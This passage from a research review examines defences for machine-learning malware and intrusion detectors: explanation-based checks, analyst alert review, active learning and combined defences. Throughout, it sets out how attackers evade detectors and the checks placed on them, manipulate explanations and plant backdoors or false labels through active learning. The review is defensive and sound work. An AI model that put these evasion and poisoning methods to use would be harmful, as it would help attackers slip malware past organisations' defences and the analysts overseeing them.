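where m is the number of attributions and F(k) is the share of the total, ignoring signs, that belongs to the k largest. The measure is 1 if all attributions are equal and 0 if a single feature gets all the credit. For the unpadded torch app, with attributions of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4, it is 0.68.

The researchers trained five kinds of detector on DREBIN features and attacked them by adding features to malware. They then compared the evenness of each app's explanation with that app's robustness score, averaged over attacks of different sizes. The table gives the correlations for IG explanations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

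| Detector | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SecSVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Evenness correlated with robustness in every case, but much more weakly for the simpler linear detectors on the newer apps. The explanation method also mattered. A linear detector has the same plain gradients for every app, so they cannot show which apps are easier to disguise. For the curved detector on the newer apps, evenness measured with plain gradients had a correlation of −0.78 with robustness, so a defender who used them would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

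These correlations compare apps within one detector, so they are better evidence about which malware is easy to disguise than about which detector to choose. Melis and colleagues also report a link between evenness and the detection rate under attack, and suggest using evenness to choose between detectors. This seems reasonable as a quick first check, since an attribution can take one gradient calculation while an attack may need thousands of steps per app. But the tests covered only attacks that add a few features in feature space, so an even explanation is weak evidence that a detector would withstand an attacker who can add hundreds of components or hide existing ones.

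Evenness is also unlikely to reveal poisoning. A backdoor string would make the explanations for apps containing it very uneven, but it would not directly affect the explanations for other apps, so the average evenness across ordinary malware would barely change.

### Flagging abnormal explanations

A more ambitious approach checks every input's explanation automatically. An evasion attack changes the features that determine the verdict, so the explanation may look unusual even when the input does not. An early version by Fidel and colleagues detected adversarial examples accurately using SHAP values from a neural network's internal layers, but they tested it only on images.

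Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, applied the idea to an intrusion detector for internet-connected devices. They computed SHAP values for the 39 features of each connection and used them to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder saw only explanations of unaltered traffic, it should reconstruct abnormal ones badly. The system flags an input if

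‖z − ẑ‖² > 0.02

where z is the list of SHAP values and ẑ is the reconstruction. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of unaltered validation samples would exceed it. They then tested the system on 10,000 unaltered samples and 10,000 adversarial ones for each of three attacks. DeepFool, the one not yet introduced, looks for the smallest change that reverses the verdict.

| Attack | Adversarial samples flagged by the SHAP check | Flagged by the comparison model |
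|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 89.8% |
| PGD | 100% | 92.1% |
| DeepFool | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| False alarms on unaltered samples | 0.45% | 2.65% |

These high figures probably overstate how well the check would work in a real network, because the attacks changed the features directly, without ensuring that real traffic could produce the resulting values. Under FGSM, the time between packets rose from the 33rd most important feature to the 2nd. Under PGD, the feature that records whether a connection uses Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, rose from 37th to 10th. A connection either uses Telnet or does not, so a slightly altered value for this feature matches no real connection. The check may partly have learned to recognise such impossible records.

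It is also unclear what kind of traffic the false-alarm rate covers. The paper describes the autoencoder's inputs as explanations of malicious samples. But the detector passes successfully disguised attacks as harmless, so a deployed check would have to examine the traffic it passes, nearly all of which really is harmless. If the 10,000 unaltered samples were mostly ordinary attacks, the 0.45% rate is a poor guide to how often the check would flag a harmless connection.

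Even if the rate holds for harmless traffic, it may be too high for a busy network. If one connection in 1,000 is a disguised attack, a million connections would include 1,000 attacks. The check would catch about 990 of them but also flag about 4,500 harmless connections, so only 18% of its alerts would be correct.

The comparison with adversarial training is also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues describe the comparison model in one place as trained on FGSM examples and in another as an autoencoder trained only on clean data. They also list identical average SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool for every feature, although the two attacks work differently. This may be a mistake in the table, since the detection rates differ, but they do not explain it.

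The experiment's most important omission is an adaptive attack, one that also tries to keep the explanation looking normal. The attackers knew the detector's internals but tried only to change its decision.

Sharma and colleagues tested evasion, not poisoning. A similar check for poisoning could in principle look for groups of training samples whose explanations all depend on the same strange feature, much as activation clustering looks for groups in a network's internal activity. But a check trained on already poisoned data may learn to treat the trigger's explanation as normal.

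### Helping an analyst judge an alert

Security analysts use alerts to decide what to escalate, how to contain an attack and what to investigate afterwards. Neupane and colleagues argue that unexplained alerts make these decisions harder. A good explanation can point to the malicious behaviour. When Warnecke and colleagues explained an Android detector's decisions on one malware family, LRP and IG highlighted the same sequence of instructions in every sample. The sequence belonged to code that intercepted text messages and phone calls, stored the details and sent them to an outside server.

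Explanations are less helpful when they are too long or at the wrong level of detail. For one sample from that family, LRP marked 14 instructions as clearly relevant, while LEMNA marked 2,048. For the vulnerability detector, the explanations highlighted many semicolons and brackets, from which an analyst could learn little about the flaw.

Explaining alerts helps against evasion mainly in borderline cases, such as the phishing pages that a commercial detector classified with low confidence and passed to analysts. Explanations might also help against poisoning, if an analyst notices that an alert on a harmless app rests on a spoofed pattern and corrects the label before the next training run. An accurate explanation does not guarantee that analysts will use it well.

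### Explanations as a guide for attackers

Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, say that explainability in security can also expose the model to attack. If an explanation gives the torch app's web address 0.9, the app's author learns that the address is well worth hiding. Plain gradients would also show which absent components to add. Melis and colleagues report that Rosenberg and colleagues attacked a malware classifier by using explanation algorithms to find the most relevant features and changing those first. Explanations can also guide poisoning, as the earlier example of explanation-guided backdoors showed.

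A company could limit this by showing explanations only to its own staff, but an attacker may be able to make their own. Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute models on the outputs of two detectors and compared the substitutes' explanations with those of the original detectors. About 70% of the top ten features matched for Android malware, and about 55% matched for PDF files. They intended this to let outside auditors use better explanation methods. An attacker who can query the detector often enough could do the same, and would not need a perfect match to find a few useful features.

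### Fooling the detector and the explanation together

An attacker can also try to make the explanation misleading. Zhang and colleagues' attack, as Warnecke and colleagues summarise it, looks for the change δ that minimises

d_p(f(x + δ), c) + λ × d_e(g(x + δ), g(x))

The first term measures how far the detector's verdict is from the one the attacker wants, c. The second measures how far the new explanation, g(x + δ), is from the original one, and λ sets the weight of this second term. The result is an input that the model misclassifies but whose explanation looks almost the same as before. A check for abnormal explanations would have to withstand this kind of adaptive attack.

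Some explanation methods do limit what the attacker can achieve. IG and SHAP values must add up to the difference between the input's score and a baseline score. To lower the torch app's score from 0.7 to −0.3, an attacker therefore has to lower its attributions by a total of 1.0. However, the attacker could spread this change over 20 added components worth −0.05 each, instead of two worth −0.5 each. The three largest attributions would stay the same, and the sum of the squared changes would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. Since Sharma and colleagues' check also uses squared differences, it might well miss such an attack.

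A different attack, by Dombrowski and colleagues, keeps the verdict roughly constant but changes the explanation to almost anything the attacker chooses. Malware could then trigger an alert with an explanation that leads an analyst to dismiss it. Slack and colleagues attack LIME and SHAP, which create altered inputs so unlike real data that a program can recognise them. Someone who controls the system can send those inputs to a second, innocent-looking model, so that the explanation describes that model instead of the one making the decisions. This attack requires much more access than evasion does, so it is a greater concern for an organisation that buys a detector from a supplier it does not fully trust.

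An attacker who controlled the training process could in principle combine these ideas with a backdoor, by training the model to classify any file containing the trigger as harmless and produce an ordinary-looking explanation. An audit based on explanations would then find nothing unusual in those files.

It is uncertain how well these attacks would work on security tools. The attacks by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues rely on tiny changes, which suit images much better than the yes-or-no features of Android apps. Warnecke and colleagues gave all six explanation methods their lowest rating for robustness, but they based this on existing literature, not on attacks of their own. They think attackers could adapt these attacks to programs with more research.

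A few countermeasures offer partial protection. A deterministic method such as IG or LRP removes random variation that could hide an attacker's manipulation. Mohseni and colleagues recommend stating which data an explanation is based on and having experts check it against what the program does. Comparing several methods could make manipulation harder, but they disagree so often on ordinary inputs that disagreement alone is a poor sign of manipulation. Adversarial training might also make explanations steadier, although they could still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues cite a survey in which Noppel and Wressnegger argue that explanation methods can be effective defences if they resist manipulation. To find out whether a particular check resists it, its designers would have to attack the detector and the explanation together, using changes that could occur in a working program or a real connection.

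## What can human analysts catch, and what do they miss?

Explanations help only if someone acts on them. In a large organisation, that is usually the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its computers and networks. People can support a machine-learning detector by reviewing its alerts, labelling new samples so that engineers can retrain it, and approving or refusing changes to its data and model.

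A successful evasion attack raises no alert, so analysts who review alerts never see disguised malware like the padded torch app. They can catch a disguised attack only if the disguise partly fails or another tool raises an alert. The disguise partly failed for the phishing pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' study, which the detector could not classify confidently and passed to analysts.

### How many alerts are real

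Suppose a detector examines one million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 9% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, a day's alerts take about 92 hours, or more than eleven eight-hour shifts.

Now suppose attackers learn to disguise their work, and 60% of those 99 events evade detection. True alerts fall to about 40, but the whole queue shrinks only from about 1,100 to 1,040. A 5% drop would probably look like ordinary variation, so the reviewers would have no reason to suspect that most attacks were now getting through. Lowering the detection threshold might bring some of the disguised attacks back into the queue, but if that raised the false-positive rate to 1%, the reviewers would face about 10,000 false alerts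 a day.

Real alert queues can be much longer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts that one SOC collected over four years, nearly 80,000 a day. No team could read that many individually, so most of the review has to be filtering and grouping.

### Alert review in practice

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 SOC practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven SOCs. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and two disagreed. Respondents were more divided on whether their tools frequently miss security events, with five agreeing, six disagreeing and nine neutral. This is unsurprising, since analysts see false alarms every day but learn about a missed attack only if something else reveals it.

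According to the interviews, most false positives are what analysts call benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects what it was designed to detect but there is a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert may report an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. In a strict false alarm, there was no security event. A more accurate detector would reduce strict false alarms, but an analyst needs to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. This distinction may explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem.

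Analysts who are used to dismissing a certain kind of benign trigger may also dismiss an alert about an attack that resembles it, letting the attacker through even though the detector worked.

The retailer Target suffered a breach of this general kind in 2013, although its attackers had not disguised anything to fool a machine-learning model. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new $1.6 million malware-detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. The researchers say most SOCs avoid automated responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business.

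They also warn that validating so many alarms is tedious and can eventually make analysts less responsive to them. Some SOCs add to the pressure by judging analysts on how many cases they close. But these findings come from a small group, recruited through the researchers' contacts and working mostly for security companies. They reflect how analysts see their work and don't measure how often analysts dismiss a real attack.

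In a more recent field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from that SOC and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification.

If analysts were right 83% of the time about true and false alerts alike, those in the example above would escalate 82 of the 99 real alerts, dismiss the other 17, and escalate 170 of the 1,000 false ones. This is a rough illustration, since 12 people from one SOC can't establish a general error rate, and the rate may well differ between true and false alerts.

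The poor justifications seem at least as important as the error rate. An experienced analyst may recognise a familiar alarm without being able to say why, and still be right. But attackers who try to look familiar exploit this kind of recognition, and a colleague can't check a judgement if nobody can explain it. Labels without reasons are also harder to correct later if they end up in a training set.

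### What practitioners want from machine learning

Analysts can only work with the tools their organisations buy, and resistance to attack seems to play a small part in that choice. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, from front-line analysts to senior managers. Few named robustness to adversarial attacks as a key factor in adopting a tool. They cared more about whether the tool classified correctly, and considered false positives the worst drawback of machine learning. They generally wanted to use machine learning alongside rules written by experts.

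This preference has some security value. The participants thought rules were easier to evade than machine-learning tools but worried less about attackers poisoning them. An attacker who has to get past both may therefore need two different methods. Rules were not always easier to understand, though, especially when they were complicated or someone else had written them.

Mink and colleagues also asked about four kinds of explanation: the features that mattered most, the model's confidence, similar examples, and relevant events in the object's history. Participants found these useful for checking whether the model was working properly, but to deal with an alert they also needed to know what had happened before it and what to do next. For instance, a list of influential features doesn't show whether the attacker has reached other machines.

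Some participants feared that explanations would overload analysts with information or mislead them. Both fears are reasonable, because explanation methods often disagree and attackers can manipulate some of them. But interviews can't show whether explanations improve decisions or make analysts trust the model too much. To find out, researchers would have to give comparable analysts the same alerts with and without explanations, and include cases where the model is wrong.

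### Choosing what analysts label

The second role, labelling, matters because detectors become less accurate over time. Chen, Ding and Wagner, in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on a year of apps and found that its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. Analysts can't label everything that arrives, so defenders use active learning, in which an algorithm selects a few new samples for analysts to label. *Trident* (2026) calls this the predominant technique against concept drift, but says it takes up a lot of experts' time.

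The most common way to select samples is uncertainty sampling. If the detector estimates a probability p that a sample is malicious, its uncertainty is

u = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

Uncertainty peaks at 0.5, when the detector assigns both verdicts equal probability. Suppose three new apps have probabilities of 0.03, 0.46 and 0.98. Their uncertainties are 0.03, 0.46 and 0.02, so the analyst receives the second app. The rationale is that the detector has little to learn from an app it already classifies with confidence.

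Another measure of uncertainty is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. A smaller gap means more uncertainty. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (Chung, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three classes, whose probabilities are 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20. The first measure gives 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, and the gap is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. With only two classes, malicious and harmless, both measures rank samples in the same order.

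Uncertainty sampling has the same weakness as alert review. If an attacker disguises malware well enough to lower its predicted probability of being malicious to 0.03, it will be among the last samples the algorithm selects. Attackers can work towards this. *Trident* cites research finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal and keep changing them until nothing detects them.

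In *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ziai (2019) started with 1,000 labelled network connections and requested up to 100 more labels, one at a time. With a random forest and uncertainty sampling, which selects the connections the model is least certain about, ten more labels raised the average F1 score from 0.90 to 0.98. Labels for ten randomly chosen connections raised it only to 0.91. No analyst was involved, because the labels came from KDD Cup 1999, an old benchmark, and the experiment assumed they were all correct.

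Results were worse for Nmap scans, in which an attacker probes a network for weak points. According to Ziai, these scans made up less than 0.01% of the original data. A model trained on all the labels relied heavily on the number of bytes sent, but the first model, trained on only 1,000 connections, did not. Later requests for labels did not correct this, because the algorithm kept selecting connections for which the model's predictions were uncertain, not ones that would have revealed the mistake.

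A partial remedy is to select some samples because they are unusual, even when the model is confident about them. In *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, Ongun, Tian and colleagues (2021) did this for attacks that misuse legitimate programs already on a computer, such as a Windows tool for managing certificates that attackers also use to download or unpack malicious files. Their system selected both uncertain and anomalous commands. Starting with few labels, it reached precision and recall above 97% for almost all classes in fewer than 30 rounds.

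To show that the approach was practical, the researchers also had an experienced security analyst label commands that the system had selected. They assumed that attackers could not reach the labelling process, which seems fair for their setting because labelling takes place on secure servers. But attackers still choose which commands to run, so they have some influence over what the analyst sees.

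### When the analyst is unsure too

Samples that confuse a detector may also confuse a person. Chung and colleagues worked with a financial company that wanted to detect employees sending company data to their own email addresses. All ten employees in the group who had the necessary expertise labelled emails as part of their normal duties. For privacy reasons, they could see the subject lines and attachment names but not the contents.

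An outside supplier had trained a model on the company's manual labels, and 96% of the emails it flagged were false alarms. The researchers suspected that poor labels were partly to blame. They also expected that labelling one ambiguous email after another would frustrate analysts. They therefore showed the analysts mostly emails that the model rated high-risk, plus a few uncertain and random ones.

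The randomly chosen samples in such a selection may be more valuable for security than their number suggests. Only they give a confidently misclassified sample the same chance as any other of reaching a person. That chance is still small. If ten of 100,000 samples were well-disguised attacks and analysts labelled 200 at random, they would have about a 2% chance of seeing even one.

### Recovering from false labels

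New labels can repair a poisoned detector or damage it further. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) calls poisoning a notable concern for active learning, but also cites evidence that active learning can reduce the effects of poisoning.

In *RPAL*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) measured how long such a recovery takes. They used about 130,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They flipped between 2% and 16% of the labels in the 2014 training data, then tested the detector month by month on apps from the next two years. As new apps arrived, they used uncertainty sampling to choose between 2% and 16% of them to label and add to the training data. They considered the detector recovered when its F1 score came within 0.02 of an unpoisoned model's.

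The table shows the first month in which a detector using DREBIN features recovered. The figures in brackets give the share of months from then on in which it stayed within that margin.

| Share of new apps labelled | 2% of training labels flipped | 4% flipped | 8% flipped | 16% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 (62%) | 16 (44%) | 21 (50%) | Not within 24 |
| 4% | 8 (82%) | 12 (62%) | 19 (33%) | Not within 24 |
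| 8% | 7 (78%) | 8 (71%) | 14 (64%) | Not within 24 |
| 16% | 4 (86%) | 10 (80%) | 14 (82%) | 19 (67%) |

Active learning helped, but slowly. Even with 2% of labels flipped, the detector took four to nine months to recover, and its performance often fell again afterwards. Labelling more apps brought diminishing returns. When 8% of labels were flipped, doubling the share of apps that analysts labelled from 8% to 16% did not speed up recovery. With an average of about 3,600 apps a month in the dataset, that meant examining roughly 580 apps a month instead of 290.

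The choice of features also affected recovery. MaMaDroid, a detector that models an app's behaviour, usually had a lower F1 score than DREBIN. Yet when 16% of labels were flipped, MaMaDroid recovered within 24 months at every labelling rate, while DREBIN did so only at the highest rate. A detector that performs better on ordinary data may therefore not recover better from poisoning.

In *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to 2018 and to three types of classifier. With a looser margin of 0.05, recovery took nine months on average, and the detectors then stayed within the margin 70% of the time. They call this passive recovery because active learning is meant to deal with concept drift and repairs the poisoning only as a by-product, without looking for the false labels or removing them.

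Both experiments used the dataset's stored labels in place of analysts, so every new label was as accurate as the dataset itself. Real analysts make mistakes, which would probably slow recovery. The poisoning was also fairly simple. McFadden and colleagues leave poisoning that takes account of time, and attacks that alter real apps, for future research. An attacker who kept adding false labels each month could presumably delay recovery much longer than one who stopped after the initial training.

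A recovery in F1 score is also little evidence that a detector is free of backdoors, because a backdoor need not affect the score on ordinary apps. Uncertainty sampling is unlikely to find backdoors either, because a strong trigger makes the detector classify malware as harmless with high confidence.

### Poison designed to be selected

Active learning also gives attackers a new way into the training data. A poisoner normally can't control whether the defender uses the planted samples, but if the defender selects uncertain samples, the attacker can make the planted ones look uncertain. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which an attacker with access to the model's internals shapes poisoned samples so that the selection algorithm is more likely to choose them. Because these samples are correctly labelled, a labeller who makes no mistakes could still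 help to plant the backdoor.

Analysts' labelling mistakes create a further risk. If analysts tend to be unsure about the same samples as the model, an attacker who submits borderline samples is also submitting the ones that analysts are most likely to mislabel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts label 500 samples a month and mislabel 2% of ordinary samples but 20% of ambiguous ones. With no attack, they make ten mistakes. If 100 of the 500 are ambiguous samples from the attacker, they make 28, even though the attacker hasn't changed any labels. The mistakes on ambiguous samples would also lie close to the boundary between malicious and harmless, where they may do more damage than mistakes elsewhere.

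Defenders could limit the damage by asking two analysts to label each borderline sample and leaving it out of training if they disagree. This would double the labelling work for those samples. Attackers could also waste analysts' time by submitting many ambiguous files, which could use up the month's labelling budget and leave more useful files unlabelled.

Automatic labels are not a safe alternative. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sends ordinary-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The system labels them as spam because of the address, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) presents label spoofing, which exploits antivirus engines in a similar way. An analyst who read the emails or examined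 the apps might well notice the problem, but automatic labelling is used to avoid that manual work.

### Malware that must avoid the analyst as well

If analysts examine unusual samples, an attacker has to fool the malware classifier without making a sample look unusual. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested how much harder this makes an attack. A neural network classified programs, and a separate drift detector found those that differed most from the training data. Each month, the 500 most drifted samples went to an analyst, who was assumed to recognise all the malware among them. These were 8% of the month's samples in BODMAS, a Windows dataset, and 12% in AndroZoo, an Android one.

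The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build substitute models. The researchers used these models to compute a single set of feature changes to apply to all malware. The changes could only increase feature values, and in BODMAS the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features. Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On AndroZoo, the success rate rose from 72.1% with 50 added features to 98.9% with 500.

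One of the drift detectors, CADE, made large changes risky. It places each sample in a compressed space and measures its distance, d, from the centre of each class. The sample's anomaly score for a class is

a = |d − m| / (b × m)

where m is the median distance for that class's training samples and b is a constant. The drift score is the lower of the two classes' anomaly scores, so a sample counts as drifted only if it is unusual for both. For example, let m be 2 for each class and b be 1. Lightly disguised malware at a distance of 3 from the harmless centre and 6 from the malicious one has anomaly scores of 0.5 and 2, and therefore a drift score of 0.5. Heavily disguised malware at distances of 10 and 14 has a drift score of 4. The classifier may pass both as harmless, but the second is much more likely to reach the analyst.

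In the experiments, increasing the changes beyond a certain size lowered the attacker's overall success, because more of the altered malware ended up among the 500 samples. Miller and colleagues had warned against assuming that stronger attacks always do better, since they may also be easier to detect.

The benefit depended on how the defender chose the samples. The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures how far a sample lies from the boundary between the classes. Malware that has moved far onto the harmless side therefore looks typical of harmless software, and large changes often remained effective. On BODMAS, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the malware classifier's own internal representation than when it used a separately trained one. Defenders who want analysts to catch evasion should therefore use separate models to classify samples and to choose which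 ones analysts see.

Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors. The attacker added a trigger to harmless programs, which the analyst correctly labelled harmless. When the BODMAS training data included 1,000 of these programs and the attacker could make only small changes, the trigger got up to 85.5% of malware past the classifier. The same changes had succeeded 77.7% of the time without poisoning, so the backdoor added about 8 percentage points. The backdoors that succeeded 100% of the time used larger changes that evaded the classifier just as often without poisoning.

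Adding more poisoned samples sometimes backfired against the combined system. CADE's model has to keep the poisoned programs distinguishable from one another, and as their number grew, it moved programs with the trigger further from the centre of the harmless programs. This made malware with the trigger look more unusual.

These results suggest that even a small amount of human review can restrict attackers, but assuming a perfect analyst makes the defence look stronger than it would be in practice. None of the labelling experiments in this section tested real analysts against an attacker who was trying to corrupt the labels. Ongun and colleagues and Chung and colleagues used real analysts but no such attacker, while McFadden and colleagues and Yang and colleagues included an attacker but replaced the analyst with stored or assumed labels.

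### Approving new data and models

In the third role, a person decides whether a batch of new data may enter the training set, or whether a retrained model may replace the old one. This check comes after labelling but before any damage to users, so it is a good point to stop poisoning.

A defender who already has data known to be clean can check a new batch by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing their accuracy on clean validation data. As Miller and colleagues explain, a drop in accuracy can reveal poisoning meant to make the detector useless. The check does not work if the data was poisoned from the start and nobody knows which part is clean.

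This check can also give false reassurance, since it would miss most backdoors, and Tao and colleagues' attack on adversarial training even raised ordinary accuracy. It would be better to also run evasion attacks on the old and new models, and to reject the new one if the attacks succeed more often against it.

The approver should also look at how the labels were assigned. In the spam attack, each label correctly applies the rule that email from blacklisted addresses is spam, so checking labels against that rule would not expose the attack. But someone who examined the whole batch might notice that a few blacklisted addresses were suddenly sending many ordinary emails.

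Changes to a tool's settings need approval too. Target's staff may have had good reasons to switch off automatic deletion, but with it off, the company depended entirely on someone acting on the alarm.

It is less clear who has the skills for this role. SOC analysts know about attacks but may not understand how training data affects a model, while the people who build models may know little about attackers. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) studied the barriers that keep companies from defending their machine-learning systems in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. The quotation in the title suggests that one barrier is that some practitioners don't see security as part of their job. An approver with this view is unlikely to ask for an evasion test before signing off a more accurate model.

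## Where do combined defences help, and where do they fail?

Hardened models, explanations and analysts can make up for one another's weaknesses only if each fails against different attacks. The table shows the stage at which each defence acts, the attacks it can stop and what it tends to miss.

| Stage | Defence | What it can stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Filters, provenance checks and human approval of new data | Poisoning with suspicious files or labels | False labels from a trusted source, correctly labelled backdoors |
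| Training | Adversarial training | Evasion with changes that the training attack can make, some backdoors | Evasion with other changes, false labels |
| Training | Audits based on explanations | Evasion and backdoors that exploit a feature the audit exposes | Triggers that affect only the attacker's own files |
| Training | Active learning with analysts' labels | Lasting damage from false labels, though slowly | Malware that the model confidently passes |
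| Decision | Automatic checks for abnormal inputs or explanations | Evasion that leaves unusual traces | Evasion designed to look normal |
| Review | Analysts who read alerts and explanations | Evasion that only partly works | Attacks that raise no alert |

Several of these defences miss the same malware. When the model confidently classifies malware as harmless, the tool raises no alert, uncertainty sampling does not select it for review, and the explanation may look ordinary too. Combining the defences therefore adds less protection than it would if they failed independently.

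Most defences address either evasion or poisoning. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) try to address both with one procedure for image classifiers. They start with a trained model that contains a backdoor and run an untargeted evasion attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. The model assigns most of the altered images to the backdoor's target class, and these images activate much the same neurons as images with the trigger. Training the model further on the altered images, with correct labels, therefore weakens the backdoor. As the backdoor fades, the same step becomes ordinary adversarial training.

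One of these clues would disappear in malware detection, because a malware detector has only two classes and every successful evasion is classified as "harmless" whether or not there is a backdoor. The extra training might still work if the evasion attack found changes that resembled the trigger. In the earlier experiments, adversarial training also stopped backdoors only when this condition was met.

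### Counting what gets through

Suppose an organisation uses a hardened detector, an automatic explanation check on every file the detector passes, and analysts who review the files the check flags. An attacker sends 1,000 disguised malicious files. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Attacker who ignores the check | Attacker who also targets the check |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised files sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
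| Files that pass the hardened detector | 100 | 100 |
| Files that the check flags | 40 | 5 |
| Files that analysts confirm as malicious | 32 | 4 |
| Files that get through | 68 | 96 |

If a is the share that passes the detector, q the share of those that the check flags and r the share of flagged malware that analysts confirm, the share that gets through is

a × (1 − q × r)

This is 0.10 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.80) = 6.8% in the first case and 9.6% in the second. The detector and the analysts are as good as before, but the two later layers together stop 4 files instead of 32.

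The analysts would probably recognise fewer than four out of five real attacks in the second case, because they would have to dismiss a larger share of the files they receive as false alarms. If the check also flags 1% of 100,000 harmless files, they receive 1,040 files in the first case, of which 4% are malicious, and 1,005 in the second, of which 0.5% are malicious.

However, the example assumes that attackers can target the check without becoming worse at evading the detector. Keeping the explanation normal may rule out the most effective disguises. If only 60 of the 1,000 files could then pass the detector, about 58 would get through, fewer than the original 68, although the check would flag only three. A check can therefore be useful even if it rarely catches anything, so defences should be compared by the total number of files that get through.

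### Hardened detectors that keep learning

Retraining a detector to keep up with concept drift may undo the hardening. *REPLICANT* tests this over three years by updating its seven Android detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen by uncertainty sampling. The dataset contains about 225,000 apps from 2021 to 2024, so 400 is roughly 9% of an average month's apps.

The table shows clean F1 scores and attack success rates, each summarised over the whole period.

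| Detectors | Clean F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary, with active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then ordinary active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, with adversarial examples in every update | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

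Active learning alone did almost nothing against evasion. Adding it to hardened detectors improved clean performance considerably but raised white-box attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%, probably because the monthly updates contained only unaltered apps. In the earlier worked example, hardening moved the weight of an advertising library from −0.8 to −0.2. If many new harmless apps contain that library, retraining on them lowers the weight again, and the old disguise starts to work.

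The last row shows a fairly simple remedy. Each month, the researchers ran one round of their attack on the newly collected malware and added the resulting adversarial examples to the update. This kept attack success below 1% and lowered clean F1 by less than a point compared with active learning alone.

The hardened detector that was never updated is not the safest choice just because of the 0.1% in the third row. The paper's attack tests use malware that the detectors catch when it is undisguised, and a detector with an F1 score below 30% probably misses a lot of undisguised malware. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that it catches 30 of 100 undisguised malicious apps while both updated versions catch 50. If attackers then disguised all 100, and the apps already missed stayed missed, it would still catch 30. The version with ordinary active learning would catch about 40, and the one with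 adversarial examples in every update almost 50.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the attackers learned to evade detectors during the original training period and then kept the same policy for three years, while the defenders updated every month. In the paper's separate test of hardening, the white-box attack succeeded 9.9% of the time against hardened detectors. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that 0.1% and 0.6% are too low for an attacker who adapts. The attackers also didn't acquire new pieces of code, although doing so had raised success to 91.3% in another of the paper's tests.

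No analysts took part either. The labels came from the dataset, which relies on verdicts from antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Real analysts make mistakes, and the monthly attack would increase the number of harmless apps they mislabel as malware.

### Adding a detector of disguised inputs

A defender can also pair a hardened model with a second model that looks for signs of tampering. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, do this for Android malware with two neural networks. One classifies the app and the other, the checking network, scores how far the app's features depart from those of ordinary apps. The system combines them as follows:

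- If the checking network finds nothing unusual, the classifier's verdict stands.
- If the checking network flags the app and the classifier calls it malicious, the verdict is "malicious".
- If the checking network flags the app and the classifier calls it harmless, the verdict is "not sure" and the app goes for further analysis.

The checking network learns to distinguish ordinary apps from copies in which a random half or more of the features have their maximum value. The researchers then harden both networks against a simulated attacker who looks for the altered app x′ that maximises

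F(x′) − λ × ψ(x′)

Here F is the classifier's loss when the correct label is "malicious", ψ is the checking network's score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the check. Training therefore includes attacks on the whole system.

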